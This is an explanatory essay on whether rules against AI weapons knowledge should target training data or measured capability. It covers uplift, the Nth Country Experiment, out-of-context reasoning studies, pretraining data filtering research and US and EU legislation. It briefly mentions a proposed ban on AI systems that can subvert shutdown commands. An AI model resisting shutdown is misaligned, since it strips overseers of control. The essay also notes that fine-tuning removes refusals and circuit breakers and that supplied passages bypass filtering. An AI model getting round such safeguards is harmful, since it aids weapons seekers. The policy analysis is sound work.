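# Defining prohibited AI knowledge by capability, and the burden of measuring it

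## Why rules about training data do not settle what a model knows

A prohibition on AI knowledge bars an AI model from holding, or being able to pass on, information that serves some harmful purpose. The usual concern is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Legislators and AI companies have both written such rules. Drafters can define what is prohibited either by the material in the model's training data or by what the model can do. The choice determines what a developer has to prove and what an inspector would have to check.

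### How a model acquires knowledge

Most of these rules concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model. At each point the model predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct one more likely. Over hundreds of billions of predictions, the weights come to encode grammar, facts and ways of working through problems. A single fact depends on many weights and each weight contributes to many facts, so an inspector cannot look through the weights to check whether they contain a particular piece of chemistry.

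Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, selected set of examples. It also changes the weights, and developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others. A model can also learn from the prompt. This "in-context learning" happens while the model is in use and leaves the weights unchanged, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A user who pastes a textbook chapter into a conversation gives the model knowledge that lasts for that conversation and that no audit of its training data would find.

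Saying that a model "knows" something means that it can produce or apply the information when given the right input. Getting a model to show its full ability on a test can take a lot of work, such as writing better prompts, adding tools, using more computing power or training the model further. Testers call this elicitation. Safeguards limit what a deployed model will do, through refusal training, filters, monitoring and user checks. A model with strong safeguards may therefore decline a question that its weights would let it answer.

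Two more terms describe the effect on people. Uplift is the increase in a person's success at a task that is due to the model, and the baseline is the set of tools and information that the person is assumed to have without it. In symbols:

uplift = P(success with the baseline tools and the model) − P(success with the baseline tools alone)

Suppose 20 people in 100 complete a laboratory task with a search engine, and 35 in 100 complete it with a search engine and a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates AI-related biological risks, disagrees with early sceptics who held that a chatbot could tell a bad actor nothing that a search engine could not. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* he describes a stark difference between typing one question to get a synthesised answer and searching for the pieces, probably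 without success. The same article accepts that AI could lower the barriers but leaves open by how much, which is what uplift is meant to measure.

### Two ways to write the prohibition

An exposure clause defines what is forbidden by the contents of the training data. A specimen, made up for illustration:

> No developer shall train a model on documents that explain how to make a CBRN weapon.

A capability clause defines it by what the model can do or help someone do:

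> No developer shall release a model that gives a novice a substantially better chance of making a CBRN weapon than a search engine alone would.

Compliance with the exposure clause is easier to check. A developer chooses its own training data, can keep a record of it, and knows whether a given document is included before spending anything on pretraining. An inspector can search the same record. Under the capability clause, nobody can check compliance until a model exists, and then only by testing it, which leaves room for dispute over words like "substantially" and "novice."

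The exposure clause does not reliably produce the outcome its drafters presumably care about. People and machines can work out forbidden knowledge from permitted knowledge, so leaving something out of the training data does not guarantee that the model lacks it. This derivability problem would remain even if a developer removed every listed document.

### The human case: the Nth Country Experiment

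Long before language models, an American weapons laboratory tested this problem on physicists. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young men with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. Four countries had the bomb at the time, and China was about to become the fifth. The National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes declassified US records, has compiled the little documentation available. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work; Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), they had little to no experience with nuclear physics. The laboratory wanted a "credible" design with a militarily significant yield, which would give a small country influence in its foreign relations.

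To keep classified information from the physicists, the laboratory limited them to open literature and unclassified computing and technical help. They dealt with the supervising committee only in writing, because a committee member's expression might have told them they were on the right track. The laboratory had planned on one year, but the work lasted until April 1967 and took about three person-years. It ended with a "hypothetical test" of the finished design on paper.

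It is less clear than popular retellings suggest that the design would have worked. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a senior weapons designer at the laboratory, told the pair it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The historian Alex Wellerstein concluded in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) that "we have no evidence that it was a success". He pointed out that the official report is so heavily redacted that the technical verdict is missing, and that the surviving fragments are discouraging. Two laboratory reviewers, using computer codes that the young physicists did not have, reached different figures and thought the pair's confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted.

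The National Security Archive's later collection somewhat strengthens the evidence that the experiment succeeded. It includes a State Department notice that the physicists had achieved a workable design, and Frank's introduction to the classified briefings, in which he listed the experiment's success among the few facts about it that were not secret. These are officials' summaries, and the calculations behind them are still blacked out. But people with access to the full results made them at the time, so they are better evidence than a remark recalled decades later.

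Frank also gave reasons not to generalise. He suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. He also doubted that a few sheets of paper could transfer the understanding that weapons work requires, much of which is tacit, meaning that people acquire it through practice and from colleagues. Building a bomb also takes much more than a design, and obtaining the fissile material remains the largest obstacle. The public literature may also have contained some secret information, since the physicists recorded what they took to be possible security leaks, both in print and around the laboratory.

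Even a modest reading of this evidence raises the derivability problem. Able people without weapons experience used open sources to produce a design that professionals took seriously, even though the secret documents were withheld from them. They had a large advantage over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos because they already knew that a bomb could be built, and two decades of published work on the relevant physics also helped.

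The physicists held security clearances, so under American law any weapon design information they produced was "born classified", meaning it was secret from the moment they wrote it down, even though their sources were public. The law applied to the content of the information, however someone had arrived at it. A capability clause takes a similar approach to a model by restricting what it can do, whatever data it was trained on.

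### The machine case: inferring what the data leaves out

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the standard demonstration for language models, though it used models that are now several generations old. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues started from the worry behind the exposure clause, that a model might piece together a dangerous fact that a developer had censored if hints of it remained scattered through the training documents.

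The researchers tested this with harmless substitutes. In the best-known task, they picked five large cities, including Paris, and gave each a meaningless label such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the distance or direction between the labelled place and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement said which city the label stood for, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised. When asked outright which city a label stood for, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing among the five. It could also answer questions that depended on knowing the city, such as what people commonly eat in City 50337.

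Another task used coin flips. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips at 90% confidence, so no single training example reveals the bias. The fine-tuned models were poor at stating the bias exactly, but the probabilities they assigned to the two values let the researchers correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models by the coin in their training data, so the information had accumulated in the weights. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training documents into the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed at both the cities task and the coin task, which suggests that the fine-tuned models made the inference during training rather than when they were questioned.

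Treutlein and colleagues found that results varied considerably between runs and with the wording of prompts, and that performance fell as the hidden structure grew more complex. They thought the models of the time were unlikely to show the ability where it would matter for safety. The experiments also made the task easier by supplying thousands of clear clues about the same few facts, whereas in a real training corpus the clues are scattered among irrelevant documents. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

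Later work has broadened the finding, but the effect still does not look dependable. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned the newer GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, with no examples of how they talked, then showed it sample replies and asked for its name. It could identify the chatbot that always answers in German, but for the one that uses only words beginning with a vowel, seeing the samples made the right name less likely than before. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a simpler case, whether a model that meets "a < b" and "b < c" only in training can infer "a < c". Performance changed with the complexity of the task. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises a stranger result from earlier work, in which a model fine-tuned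 to give nineteenth-century names for birds starts to act in general as though it came from the nineteenth century.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the city experiment, has since written an introduction to this line of work, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026). He defines the ability as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when the reasoning does not appear in the text in front of the model. For example, a model might be asked who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and have to answer at once, without writing down the year. Evans calls blog posts from 2025 on this kind of chaining a notable update on earlier results. He admits that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or had memorised it.

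Researchers ban written working in these experiments to study what happens inside the model. An ordinary user can let a model reason at length, step by step, with permitted documents in the prompt. Failures in these experiments are therefore rather weak evidence of what a model could derive in normal use.

There may still be a limit to what a model can work out from its training data. In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) argues that language models have mastered generalising from patterns and are fast improving at formal deduction, but have no mechanism for producing new explanatory hypotheses of the kind that led Einstein to general relativity. Even if he is right, that limit would do little to reassure someone drafting a weapons rule, because people already have most of the knowledge such a rule forbids, and it rests on published science. Reconstructing it may require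 patience and deduction more than a new theory.

### Checking that the data is clean

The argument so far has assumed that the forbidden material is absent from the training data. Developers of "historical" language models have found that even this is difficult to confirm. They train models from scratch on text written before a cutoff date, which is about as simple as an exclusion rule can be. Talkie, one of the largest such models, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of English text from before 1931, according to *Introducing talkie*. To keep the corpus clean, its developers had to avoid modern AI tools for reading scanned pages, because these can insert present-day facts into old documents, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains.

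*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test of several historical models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The models mostly kept to their cutoffs, but the researchers concluded that the test could not rule out leakage of later text. Even a correct answer about an event before the cutoff might come from a modern account of it. A rule against "documents that explain how to make a CBRN weapon" would be much harder to apply than a date cutoff, because someone has to judge what counts as explaining.

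Historical models could also provide an unusually direct test of whether a model can derive knowledge that is missing from its training data. Talkie's developers ask whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity independently, as Einstein did in 1915. They take the question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, drew attention to it in April 2026. The developers raised it as a research aim and had no answer to report.

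A training set with no prohibited documents is evidence that a model lacks the prohibited knowledge, and experiments with filtered data give some idea of how strong that evidence is. It does not prove that the knowledge is absent, because the model may still be able to supply what those documents would have said. The direct way to find out is to test the model. This is the case for defining the prohibition by capability, which shifts the burden of proof from inspecting the training data to measuring what the model can do.

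## What capability clauses say and what they require

A tester applying the specimen capability clause would have to pin down six things:

1. the actor helped: a novice
2. the task: making a CBRN weapon
3. the baseline: a search engine alone
4. the size of the effect: "substantially better"
5. the object tested: the model, though the wording leaves open whether its safeguards count
6. the legal consequence: the developer may not release it

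Few real clauses settle all six. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its usefulness for weapons, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act*, in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The wording discussed here is from the bill as introduced.

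The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on the IDAIS-Beijing statement at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

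| Text | Actor helped | Task | Baseline | Size of effect | Object tested | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023 to January 2025) | Non-experts | Design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons | None stated | "Substantially" lower barrier to entry | Model alone, even if it has safeguards | Reports to the federal government |
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Anyone | Create or use a CBRN weapon, with mass casualties | Publicly accessible information | Model causes or "materially" enables the harm | Model and modified copies of it | No release or ordinary use if the risk is unreasonable |
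| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Anyone | Create or release a CBRN weapon | Publicly accessible information | "Expert-level assistance", and over 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | Developer's activity with the model, including storage | Published framework, transparency and incident reports |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Anyone | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports |
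| EU Code of Practice (2025, voluntary) | Malicious actors | Design, develop, acquire, release, distribute or use CBRN weapons or materials | None stated | "Significantly" lower barriers or greater impact | Model capability for the tiers; remaining risk for the decision | Signatory proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | Anyone | Develop or release a CBRN or cyber weapon | Publicly accessible information | Any assistance "not publicly available", with the same harm figures as SB 53 | Developer's activity, including internal use | Framework, reports and audits; emergency suspension orders |
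| IDAIS-Beijing (2024) | Any actor | Design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Implied: ability without the AI system | "Substantially" greater ability | AI system | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Non-state actors | Develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons | None stated | "Meaningfully" assist | "Model or system" | None |

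### The actor, the task and the amount of help

The choice of actor can reverse the result of a test. Executive Order 14110 covered help to non-experts. The ministers in Seoul referred to non-state actors, which include both lone amateurs and well-funded organisations with trained chemists. A model that explains undergraduate technique might help an amateur a lot but not help the chemists at all. The Californian and federal definitions name no actor, so the developer has to decide whose success to measure.

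Drafters also differ on which stages of weapons work and which types of weapon to cover. The IDAIS-Beijing scientists wrote that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". A model could breach this limit by helping someone produce a design on paper, as the Nth Country physicists did. Under SB 53, a design matters only as a step towards creating or releasing a weapon. The Seoul statement omits nuclear and radiological weapons, while the FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the usual chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear categories.

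Most of the texts describe the size of the effect with an adverb. "Substantially", "significantly" and "meaningfully" all rule out trivial help, but a tester cannot use them to decide whether a rise from 20 successes in 100 to 35 is enough. The texts often omit the baseline too, although a phrase like "lowering the barrier" makes sense only in comparison with a world without the model. The Californian and federal definitions partly fill this gap by excluding information available from other public sources.

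The most complete capability clause of the period was in SB 1047 as Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The bill defined a "hazardous capability" as one that could enable a listed harm, such as a CBRN attack with mass casualties, in a way that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". This was an uplift clause with an explicit baseline, and it also counted abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring them out. By August, before the bill reached the governor, the legislature had replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm", which it defined by what a model might cause.

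The numerical thresholds in SB 53 measure harm. Its definition of "catastrophic risk", as reproduced by the online legal database Counsel Stack, requires a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as providing "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon.

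"Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, which is different from uplift. A model could give a specialist expert-level answers that she already knew, which would provide no uplift. It could also give a beginner mediocre but well-timed advice without which he would have failed. The FRONTIER Act keeps most of California's definition but changes this phrase to "assistance that is not publicly available". The federal wording has no minimum level of expertise, so it covers the beginner's mediocre advice if nobody could have found it elsewhere. It is less clear whether it covers expert help that someone could, with effort, have assembled from journals.

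### The model alone or the deployed system

Suppose a model's weights contain enough virology knowledge to help a novice, and the developer's filters block 99% of requests for it. A tester who examines the model without the filters will find the capability, while one who uses the public version will mostly get refusals.

Executive Order 14110 covered models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards", as well as models that someone could easily modify to show the dangerous ability. This approach makes sense because users find ways around refusals, thieves may steal weights, and a developer may later publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model. It is also the only approach that works for a duty to install safeguards. If models were tested with safeguards switched on, a developer would be released from the duty as soon as it installed them.

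For a ban on release, testing the model without its safeguards is harder to defend. Knowledge of virology that could help an attacker also helps vaccine researchers, so the ban would cover many general-purpose models, including those whose safeguards work. A test of the deployed system measures what the public can get from it, but the result is valid only as long as the safeguards work. For an open-weight model, the two tests measure nearly the same thing, because anyone can download the model and train away its refusals.

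Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's framework would have to set out how it assesses whether each model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". The capability is a property of the model, but the definition of catastrophic risk depends on what the developer does with the model, so good safeguards can lower the risk without changing the capability. Publishing a model's weights or opening it to fine-tuning can count as a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment, even though the weights are unchanged.

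Signatories to the EU Code define risk tiers mainly by what the model can do, and they must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. They then decide whether to go ahead based on the risk that remains once mitigations are in place.

### Triggers and prohibitions

A trigger requires a developer to report a model, test it further or add safeguards when the model reaches some capability threshold. A prohibition makes it unlawful to have or release a model that reaches the threshold. Most of the laws and bills above are closer to triggers than to prohibitions, and in several of them the capability wording has even less effect than a trigger would.

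SB 53 applies to a developer based on the computing power used in training and, for the heavier duties, its revenue, regardless of what the model can do. The law's definition of catastrophic risk determines what the developer's required documents must cover. A large developer must publish a framework for managing such risks, issue a transparency report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. It may not make materially false statements about the risk. The law does not require it to withhold a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon.

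The FRONTIER Act has the same structure. A large developer would have to explain how it identifies risk thresholds, how it assesses each model against them, and how it uses the results to decide whether to deploy the model or use it internally. The developer would choose the thresholds and make the decision, but its discretion might shrink because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes this rulemaking power as narrow. Developers could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, for failing to publish a framework, follow it or report.

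Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must comply with the framework it has published. If a company writes that it will not deploy a model above a certain capability level without specified safeguards, that promise becomes a conditional prohibition that the state can enforce. But the company can also rewrite its framework. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would allow a material change as long as the developer published a justification within 30 days.

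According to an analysis by California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), SB 1047 would have prohibited the release or use of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and set up a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Because the test was the risk of harm, a developer could still have trained and studied a model with dangerous knowledge, and could have released it if safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level.

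The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments removed the bar and remodelled the act on California's SB 53. In both states, legislators voted for a prohibition and the governor's intervention led to a disclosure law. The disclosure model has since spread to federal legislation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the definition of catastrophic risk in the June 2026 draft that led to the FRONTIER Act largely matched those in the state laws.

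### Whether any law in force forbids a capability

Of the AI laws in the table that are in force or soon will be, none forbids a developer to train or keep a model because of the weapons knowledge it contains. Europe comes closest. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and signatories of the Code commit to develop, release or use a model only if they find those risks acceptable. This is a conditional prohibition, but signing is voluntary (Meta declined), and each signatory defines its own risk tiers and standard of acceptability. Whether or not a provider has signed, the European Commission can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a particular model after an investigation. Article 5 of the AI Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring and manipulative techniques, but it does not cover weapons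 knowledge.

Older weapons law also covers some of the same knowledge. In the United States, it is a federal crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that they use it in a violent crime, or knowing that they intend to. These offences depend on a person's state of mind, and a developer whose model turns out to be good at chemistry normally has no such intent. The "born classified" doctrine for nuclear weapon designs might cover a model's output, but this appears to be untested in court.

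*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes US export controls that briefly forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. The Department of Commerce rescinded the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. The episode shows that an administration can remove a model from public use without a capability clause, but it gave other developers no general limit on capabilities to follow.

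### International wording

The IDAIS-Beijing statement says, without exceptions, that no AI system should provide the help it describes. Its signatories, who included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, signed as individuals, so it does not bind any state or company.

Governments backed the Seoul statement, but its verb is much weaker. Ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's or system's ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons. They also agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". Under that wording, the model is assessed without safeguards, and mitigation is the expected response. China, whose scientists had helped write the Beijing red lines two months earlier, did not join the ministers' statement.

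Later texts have mostly called for a prohibition without drafting one. The statement from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 had nothing comparable on weapons, and the United States and Britain still declined to sign it. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It listed weapons of mass destruction among several examples and left the wording to negotiators.

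### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral on 23 July to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. On 19 November Trahan released a revised section-by-section summary that changes the bill's effect on state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as third-party audits and incident reporting. The revision would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does.

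According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the full revised text had not appeared by 29 November, so the July text remains the only version a developer can examine closely. Keith (2026) still described the bill as a proposal on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it has not passed by then lapse.

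Section 8 of the bill comes closest to a prohibition. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would take effect as soon as the company was served, bind its affiliates, and by default cover fine-tuned versions of the model. The Secretary could define a restriction to apply while particular safeguards are missing, so that the company could resume once it had added them. This power goes well beyond a reporting duty, because it could stop a developer from even training or using a model privately. But it forbids nothing until an official makes a written finding about a particular company and model.

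Several rival proposals follow the same pattern of general duties backed by a power to intervene. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announces the SAFE AI Act, which includes safety frameworks, incident reports and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a reported incident would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make government testing a condition of release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

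Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's forecast, lists bans on superintelligence among the ideas attracting support from both parties. One such proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, would outlaw systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The act would prohibit capabilities outright, but it concerns control over AI systems, not knowledge of weapons.

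### Why a prohibition needs finer measurement

The invented laboratory trial put the uplift at 15 percentage points (35% against 20%), but another 200 volunteers would give a somewhat different figure. With 100 people in each group, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) ≈ 0.12

The result is therefore consistent with a true uplift of about 3 to 27 points. If the law requires a safety report whenever a model gives any uplift, the trial is precise enough, since even the low end is above zero. If the law forbids release at 20 points or more, the trial cannot establish whether the model reaches that limit. Cutting the margin of error to 5 points, so that the range around a measured uplift of 15 would reach no higher than 20, would take about 600 people in each group. That margin accounts only for random variation, not for disputes about who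 counts as a novice or what the search-engine group may use.

Lawmakers can set a reporting trigger low to allow for this uncertainty, because a false alarm only means that a developer writes a report it didn't need to write. Under a ban, a developer in doubt can be sure of complying only by withholding the product, which at the leading companies means giving up an investment of billions of dollars. That gives it a strong reason to challenge the test in court, where a judge would want to know why the line is at 20 points and not at 25. Missing a capability also does more harm under a ban. A reporting law still imposes other duties, such as incident reporting, while a bare prohibition requires nothing more of a developer that passes the test.

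The gap between a trigger and a prohibition is smaller than this comparison suggests when the trigger carries heavy consequences. A duty to add safeguards that would cripple a product will provoke much the same fight as a ban. A prohibition also doesn't need a numerical threshold. SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" resembled the standards that courts apply in negligence cases, where judges and juries decide what was reasonable without a laboratory measurement. But courts usually do this after an injury, when there is a known event to examine, while a rule about mass-casualty weapons has to work beforehand. Newsom's veto message was partly based on this difficulty. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but refused to accept a solution without an empirical basis.

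The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar objection to a proposed federal framework in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It argued that there are no agreed methods for evaluating CBRN capability and that the proposal left a government body to develop them later with the companies under test. It pointed to a 2022 law that only requires cyber incidents to be reported. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials had not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

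The FRONTIER Act seems to have been written with this problem in mind. Before making a finding for an emergency order, the Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment using the department's published methods, but only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding". Without such methods, the Secretary could still suspend a model on a written statement of facts and reasons. The power could therefore be used before the science is ready, but the ban would then rest on an official's judgement about one model.

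## Whether a capability definition solves the derivability problem

The derivability problem is the main reason for drafters to accept the extra cost of enforcing a capability clause. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Lawmakers forbid weapons knowledge because of what people can do with it.
2. Whether a model memorised the knowledge, inferred it or looked it up, it can help people do the same things.
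3. A tester can measure how much a model helps without knowing where its knowledge came from.
4. Therefore a rule against giving that help covers derived knowledge too, and an inspector can enforce it without an account of the training data.

Premise 1 is easy to accept for weapons, because weapons rules protect the people who might be attacked, and it makes no difference to them how a model learned its chemistry. The premise fails for some other kinds of forbidden knowledge. A novelist may object to a company training on her book even if the model can't reproduce a line of it, because her complaint is about the copying. The other two premises are claims about how models and people behave, and researchers have tested parts of both.

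### Four models under both clauses

The two specimen clauses, one about training documents and the other about a novice's chances, treat the following four models differently.

| Model | Exposure clause | Capability clause |
|---|---|---|
| Read the forbidden documents but cannot use them | Breach | Complies |
| Read only permitted documents and derives the forbidden result | Complies | Breach |
| Succeeds only when the user supplies a document | Complies, if the document was not in the training data | Depends on who could have found the document without the model |
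| Helps experts but not novices | Depends on the training data | Complies |

Many models trained on forbidden material cannot use it, because small models retain little of their training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained a medium-sized model at Anthropic on data that still contained harmful CBRN text. They tested it on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge. The model got 33.7% right, where guessing would get 25%. An exposure clause would forbid this model, although the model would be little use to anyone building a weapon. The capability clause allows it, provided that the tester has checked whether further training would bring out more.

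Capability clauses are meant to catch a model that derives the prohibited result. The model that identified an unnamed city from distances alone is a harmless example of such derivation. An exposure clause misclassifies a model that derives the result, and forbidding more documents would not help unless the permitted science were forbidden too.

The capability clause is unclear about a model that needs a document from the user. If the document is a published paper that anyone could find in minutes, both groups in a trial would have it, and the uplift would be only what the model added by explaining it. If the document is secret, an ordinary trial would never supply it, so the model would pass. The choice of baseline therefore makes the result depend on where the knowledge came from, which the argument was supposed to make irrelevant.

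The specimen clause prohibits only models that help novices, so it permits one that helps only experts. Novices may be the wrong group to name, because a trained microbiologist stuck on one step might need only a little help to finish, while a novice could fail even with a great deal of help.

### Source and ability

Premise 2 is that the source of a model's knowledge does not affect what the model can help people do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran one of the larger public experiments relevant to this premise. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each. They gave some of the models a filtered version of the text to see whether those models would stay ignorant of sensitive biology.

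To build the filter, the researchers had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. They then flagged every training document containing at least two of the terms. Their strong filter removed everything flagged, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. A weaker version was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a classifier reviewed the flagged documents, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

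The researchers measured the result with the biology questions in WMDP. They found that a test-taker could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no clear loss.

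O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on the sensitive documents for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo it, but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

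The filter did not help when the information was in the prompt. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

This supports premise 2 for simple questions, since reading a passage worked about as well as having learned its contents. But the questions were designed to be easy for anyone with the abstract, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could guide a novice through months of work from documents alone. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the documents directly, which would limit the uplift.

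A model's training data affects how long a test result stays valid. Suppose two models score at chance on the same biology exam, one because it was never trained on the material and the other because its developer suppressed what it had learned. A capability clause treats them as equivalent on the day of the test, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning may restore the suppressed knowledge. The clause can leave training data out of its definition, but an inspector would still want the training records as evidence of whether the ability is likely to return.

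### What filtering experiments imply about derivation

If models could easily work out what a filter removed, filtering would have little effect, and that effect would probably shrink as models grew. The results so far suggest the opposite, but they cover only a limited range of model sizes.

Chen and colleagues also trained a filtered model, which scored 30.8% on WMDP against 33.7% for the unfiltered one. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the margin above guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The absolute drop is 2.9 points, and even the unfiltered model barely beat guessing. The result is consistent with both derivation and a filter that missed some of the documents.

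Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, got a much larger effect by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the forbidden subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. Both methods worked better on larger models. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions.

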